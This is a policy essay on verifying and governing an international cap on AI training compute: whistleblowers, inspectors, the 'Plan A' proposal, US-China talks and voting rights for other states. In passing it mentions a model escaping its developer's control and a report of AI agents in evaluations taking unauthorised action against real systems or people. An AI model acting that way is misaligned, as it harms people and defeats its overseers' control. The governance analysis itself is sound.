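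Government evaluators may have divided loyalties too. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House asked staff at the American centre for AI standards, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. B would have little reason to trust that centre's findings about A's companies, even if its staff were highly competent.

### Employees who know about a violation

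A secret training run needs engineers, and any of them might report it. If 50 people know about the run and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. A government hiding a run would choose loyal people and tell most of them as little as possible, so the real chance could be much lower.

The experience of the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov shows what whistleblowers risk. In 1992, a few months before Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, he revealed that the country had secretly developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok. Russia arrested and prosecuted him, then dropped the case in 1994. His evidence was good, but members of the convention did not add Novichok agents to its lists of controlled chemicals until 2019, a year after a Novichok attack in the English city of Salisbury.

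Since January 2026, California has protected some safety staff at frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. A treaty would have to extend this protection to staff who report to an international inspectorate, because a government might otherwise treat their reports as spying. States A and B could each promise not to prosecute, but an engineer in B would be unwise to rely on B's promise. The guarantor states should therefore also offer residence to informants and their families. The inspectorate would have to check each report against other evidence, because a rival company or an intelligence service could send a false one.

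### Scientists as inspectors, and the limits of participation

Independent scientists can sometimes begin checks before governments are ready. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had paused its tests, so at first there were no explosions to record. But American scientists were working in a closed region while the two governments were still arguing over whether such monitoring was feasible. AI researchers in A and B could run a similar trial on a small data centre, with their governments' permission.

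The case for limiting outsiders' involvement is strongest once the treaty is in force. Each additional person who sees a developer's records might leak them, and consultation takes time. In the earlier timetable for B's hidden chips, the guarantors responded on day 68 of a 96-day training run. A 30-day public consultation before the ruling would have delayed the response until day 98, two days after B had finished. In *Civil Society and Peace Negotiations*, Wanis-St. John and Kew (2008) accept that excluding civil society may streamline talks, but argue that its absence has drawbacks. For an AI treaty, those drawbacks are greatest while governments are writing or revising the rules, and much smaller while a council is deciding whether one building contains a forbidden run.

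Companies should not vote on violations. A developer would probably vote with its home country, out of loyalty or fear, so if the treaty barred the accuser and the accused from voting, company seats would in effect give both a vote again. Developers, unions and scientific bodies could instead have a right to submit evidence, much as ILO delegates can file complaints. The inspectorate's director would have to reply within a week. A submission should not trigger an inspection automatically, because companies would then use submissions to harass their rivals.

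Developers' knowledge would help most in the yearly review of the cap, but they would also gain most there by slanting what they report. They know better than anyone what a model trained with 10²⁶ operations can do, and many would profit from a higher limit. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about the bodies that write climate standards for business, recommends disclosing who funds such a body and keeping industry out of the choice of non-industry representatives. A and B could adopt both rules for a scientific panel that advises on the cap. The panel would publish what developers told it, with trade secrets removed, and explain which of their claims it could reproduce.

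## Should an AI agreement begin with two powers or with many?

The United States and China could probably agree on a cap faster by themselves, but they would need other countries' chip factories, data centres and inspectors to enforce it. A treaty open to everyone from the start could include those countries, but the talks might last so long that the cap would be out of date before it took effect. The order in which countries join also affects who has power later, because the first members write the rules on voting and inspection, and latecomers usually have to accept them.

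### Why two powers could go first

The most capable general-purpose models come mostly from the United States and China, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the capacity of the large AI computing clusters in its data, and China hosted 15 per cent. The data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, but the two governments could restrain most frontier training if they acted together.

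Two governments also have fewer objections to settle. Suppose each state has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a draft, independently of the others. The chance that all accept is 90 per cent for two states, 70 per cent for seven and 36 per cent for twenty. For all 193 members of the UN, it is about 1 in 20,000. A treaty can take effect without every state, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty, but they show the danger of making particular states indispensable. The treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force, though it opened for signature in 1996.

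After years of failure, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the partial test ban of 1963 in Moscow in less than two weeks, and more than a hundred states then joined. But the three governments moved that fast partly because they left out underground tests, the ones that would have required inspectors. France, which wanted to keep testing, and China, which had not yet tested a weapon, stayed out.

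American policy currently favours a small start too. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But his government has agreed to talk to China about AI risks.

### Plan A

The fullest proposal for a two-power start is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published in July 2026. It takes the form of a story about the years to 2040, but the group's announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed some of the text, describes how they would gain control of the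 chips:

1. The two powers jointly control the supply of new chips and send auditors to the companies and factories that make them.
2. They trace existing chips through customer records and by finding the large data centres.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side can audit what the other is doing.

Both countries would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use those systems to work on making superintelligence safe.

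Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, add that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, with no single global regulator. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Gan's test of the plan showed that growing stocks of compute leave less time to respond to cheating. The plan tries to address this by having the parties destroy the data centres built since the deal began if it broke down, so that neither could race faster than before.

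Plan A estimates that the two powers could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. That would leave about 300,000 of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips undetected, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in roughly ten days. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a million chips are unaccounted for, more than three times as many. Plan A can tolerate a gap of this kind because it calculates that a secret project using 1.5 per cent of a country's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A and B's cap has the stricter aim of preventing any run above 10²⁶ operations, so the same gap would defeat it.

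The plan says much less about how the two powers would settle disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators think it is safe, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents argue by phone until China gives in. A practice is forbidden once most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes this way. It doubts that any procedure would satisfy both powers, since neither would want other countries to have the deciding vote.

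A simple example shows why they might resist. Suppose A has 45 per cent of the votes, B has 35 and all other states, voting together, have 20. Any two of these three make a majority, so the other states would have as much voting power as A or B. If A had 55 per cent, it could decide everything alone. A small change in the weights could therefore leave the other states with no voting power.

One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure, but thought open research with case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present. That may be true, but the missing procedure matters more in this plan than in most, because each power could destroy the other's data centres if it accepted the loss of its own. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, whereas the sign of a dangerous AI advance might be a disputed opinion from a panel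 of experts. Two presidents in a heated argument would be badly placed to assess that opinion.

The terms are another obstacle. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Plan A's authors put the chance of the plan or something like it at only 5 to 20 per cent.

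Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects American limits to slow both countries, since Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. Gan's model includes a similar assumption. Starting with one power would avoid the bargaining, but only if American voters and companies accepted limits before China had promised anything.

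### Why many states might need to be there

If an agreement began without the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, the United States and China would have to obtain factory access and sales records by pressure. Astral Codex Ten says that the companies and factories behind AI chips are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes", but the Dutch minister who said his country would not be dictated to about ASML's sales would probably disagree. Ceasefires reached under outside pressure have tended to fail more often, and a supplier that resented the arrangement could be slow to report missing chips. The agreement would at least involve few sites, since probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process behind most AI chips, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*.

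Companies could also evade a two-power cap by using chips in other countries. If the United States and China had 90 per cent of the world's frontier chips, about two million would be elsewhere. A company that rented 100,000 of them could reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The two powers could forbid their own companies to do this, but they could not inspect a data centre in a third country without that country's consent.

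Third states could also supply inspectors in case the two powers stopped inspecting each other, as the United States and Russia did under New START. Those inspectors would be easier to recruit if the agreement had more members.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares a smaller international project to build human-level AI with one led by the UN. It describes the smaller project as more feasible, less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council and less dependent on concessions to authoritarian governments, but also as less legitimate and less likely to include China. A treaty to limit AI differs from a project to build it, and a US-China treaty would include China by definition. But other governments could still reasonably ask why two rivals should decide what everyone else may build.

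### What governments have agreed so far

Some existing arrangements began with few parties and others with many. None provides all five functions an agreement needs if it is to hold between rivals: a checkable rule, information, inspection, judgement and response.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it has agreed or proposes | Function it could serve | Can it inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | To discuss risks and benefits, and to communicate about incidents | Information | No |
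| November 2026 understanding on military AI | The United States and China, by the American account | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Rule, once it is specific enough to check | No |
| Manchester Compact | Britain proposes it for the G20 | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | Rule and information | Not yet decided |
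| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | To assess research on AI and report every year | Information | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and civil society | To discuss AI governance at regular meetings | Rule | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China proposed it in 2025 and invited other states to join | Cooperation on development, rules and standards | Rule | Not in the 2025 proposal |
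| Network of national AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding, without China | To share testing methods and run joint tests | Information | No |

The US-China arrangement is the most relevant to a two-power start. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported on 26 September that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for incidents. Officials had already discussed AI that month during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the governments planned a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

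It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in control of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later the talks were still due, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Trump and Xi discussed AI during their hour-long summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the Chinese account of that meeting doesn't mention a separate working session between specialists.

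The pledge on military AI also rests on one side's account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced it in a television interview the day after the meeting. Udinmwen describes a pledge that covers only major decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", but the article mentions no agreement about military decisions. Xi's words could cover military AI without committing China to anything specific. Outsiders can't tell what either government has promised until both publish the same wording.

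*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. They include no verification or enforcement. The channel could still be valuable if a model escaped its developer's control and one government needed to warn the other that the incident was not an attack. But it relies on each side to report its own problems, and a state secretly breaking a cap would be unlikely to report the violation.

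Analysts disagree about how much the dialogue should cover. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange of technical practice that leaves out export controls and does not attempt arms control. They recommend pairing senior officials with technical experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. IFP, an American think tank, wants the dialogue to develop joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. Putting a treaty on the agenda now could well end the talks. But testing verification equipment commits nobody to a treaty, and Plan A estimates that the equipment will take one to two years to get ready. A separate technical group could begin that work, and the dialogue would not have to wait for its results.

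The group would also work better if it were kept somewhat separate from trade policy. The first exchange took place within the trade talks, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). American restrictions on AI chips were causing friction even as the leaders met. If a tariff dispute can cancel the AI talks, the incident channel may be closed when relations are worst and the two governments most need it.

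Britain's proposal is broader but less advanced. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a Manchester Compact, under which nations would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The G20 includes both AI powers, India, Brazil and the African Union, so it is a plausible place to look for a middle-sized group. But it normally works by consensus, and an American president who opposes global rules could weaken the text or refuse it. The proposed "independent checks" would deserve the most attention, because "independent" could describe anything from an auditor chosen by the company to an international inspector.

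The two UN bodies have the widest participation, but their remit excludes military AI. The scientific panel can summarise evidence but has no right to demand it from developers. China's organisation focuses more on helping developing countries use AI. The safety institutes have the most relevant technical skills. Some have tested unreleased models, but developers generally decide what access to give them. Because China was not a founding member, their network would need new members or a partner organisation before it could serve as a neutral source of tests for A and B.

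### What twenty middle powers require

Other governments might at least be able to supply the information an international agreement needs. Schwab and colleagues examined the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have influence over AI but no frontier developer. They looked for independent evaluation, reporting of serious incidents, duties to assess serious risks, and bans with some way of detecting breaches.

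Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of those areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. Eleven had provisions in all four areas, but only five had more than one in each. Outside the EU, none legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all the evaluation bodies lacked the power to act on what they found.

The bans also do little to support early detection. They address what somebody does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system is able to do, so governments usually can't enforce them until harm has occurred. The researchers found no duties to report near misses and no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report. These gaps matter because early warnings may come from tests. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in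 which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A government that doesn't collect such reports has little to pass on through an international channel.

Schwab and colleagues count legal provisions, but a count can't show how well officials enforce them. Governments without frontier developers also have less reason to write rules for them. But a country with a large data centre could already require its operator to declare the chips and report unusually large jobs. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close some gaps at home before they agree internationally on which AI capabilities to prohibit.

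### Votes for states without frontier AI

States without frontier AI have grounds for claiming a say in decisions. They would suffer from an AI disaster as much as the countries that caused it. Those that build public services on foreign models also depend on choices made abroad. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that the countries controlling the leading AI assets will increasingly set the terms for everyone else. A cap could make this worse if the leading countries used it to keep competitors out.

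Earlier negotiations give developing countries reason to worry about being left out. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI. Schwab and colleagues note that five were Latin American, the rest were rich, and none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the text was final. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in the study, so lack of interest doesn't explain Africa's absence. Plan A would give other countries data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but Astral Codex Ten describes their status as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Without votes, these countries would depend on the two powers' continued goodwill to keep receiving those benefits.

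The usual reply is that universal bodies move too slowly. UN members agreed to create the scientific panel in September 2024, and the General Assembly appointed its 40 experts 17 months later, in February 2026. In Gan's example, a pause that began when members agreed to create the panel would by then have had about two months left before cheating became advantageous. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Even when a universal body outvotes a leading AI power, it can't make that power open its data centres.

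However, a large membership need not slow urgent decisions, because not every member has to take part in them. The chemical weapons treaty has 193 members, but a council of 41 of them has 12 hours to block a challenge inspection. An AI agreement could have a similarly wide membership and leave urgent rulings to a few states elected by the rest. Slowness is a better argument against negotiating the first text with everyone, or letting every member vote on whether B's warehouse contains a forbidden training run.

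The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer offers a model for slower decisions. Seven richer and seven poorer countries sit on the committee that runs its fund for developing countries. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. A and B's treaty could similarly require both powers and a majority of the other members to approve changes to the cap.

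### A small core with a fixed way in

The Montreal Protocol also shows how a small core can grow. It could take effect once 11 states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals had ratified it, so no single small state could hold it up. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with outsiders and gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. China and India joined after the parties created a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries comply, and every UN member has now ratified the agreement. AI is a harder case. Industry found substitutes for most of the chemicals, and nobody expected to gain a military advantage by making them secretly.

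*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency certify each state's regulation of frontier AI, and that states without a certificate be barred from importing advanced chips. This gives outsiders a strong reason to join, but the certification standard would have to be set carefully. If it required states to legally oblige developers to undergo evaluation, every jurisdiction outside the EU in Schwab and colleagues' sample would fail today. A country with no frontier developer should need only an accurate chip register and a promise to admit inspectors.

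The same proposal would have the United States and its allies train frontier models together. China would probably see a chip club built around that project as an extension of American export controls. The core should therefore include both powers, and it also has to include the supplier states, because they have the delivery records. For A and B's treaty, that means starting with seven states.

| Stage | Who joins | What they accept | What they gain |
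|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | A, B and the five guarantors | The cap and inspections for A and B; reporting or support duties for the guarantors | A check on the rival, or a seat on the first council |
| Within a year | States hosting at least 10,000 advanced chips | The cap, a chip register and inspections | Continued chip supplies and a vote on the cap |
| From the second year | Any other state | The cap and reports of chip imports | Access to shared computing and a vote on the cap |

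A small core may have little reason to share power once it has what it wants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and India has refused to join because it considers the treaty discriminatory. A and B's first agreement should therefore set out when later members can join, on what conditions, and with what voting rights. Otherwise, each new member would need approval from both A and B, and either could exclude a state that seemed likely to vote with the other.

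The treaty also needs a default in case the voters can't agree on a new cap. Leaving the old cap in place would favour the developers, because even by the slowest estimate Barnett cites, the cap would have to fall to a third of its level each year to hold capabilities steady. If the cap fell at that rate unless both powers and a majority of the other members voted to keep or raise it, A and B would need other states' support to let AI advance.
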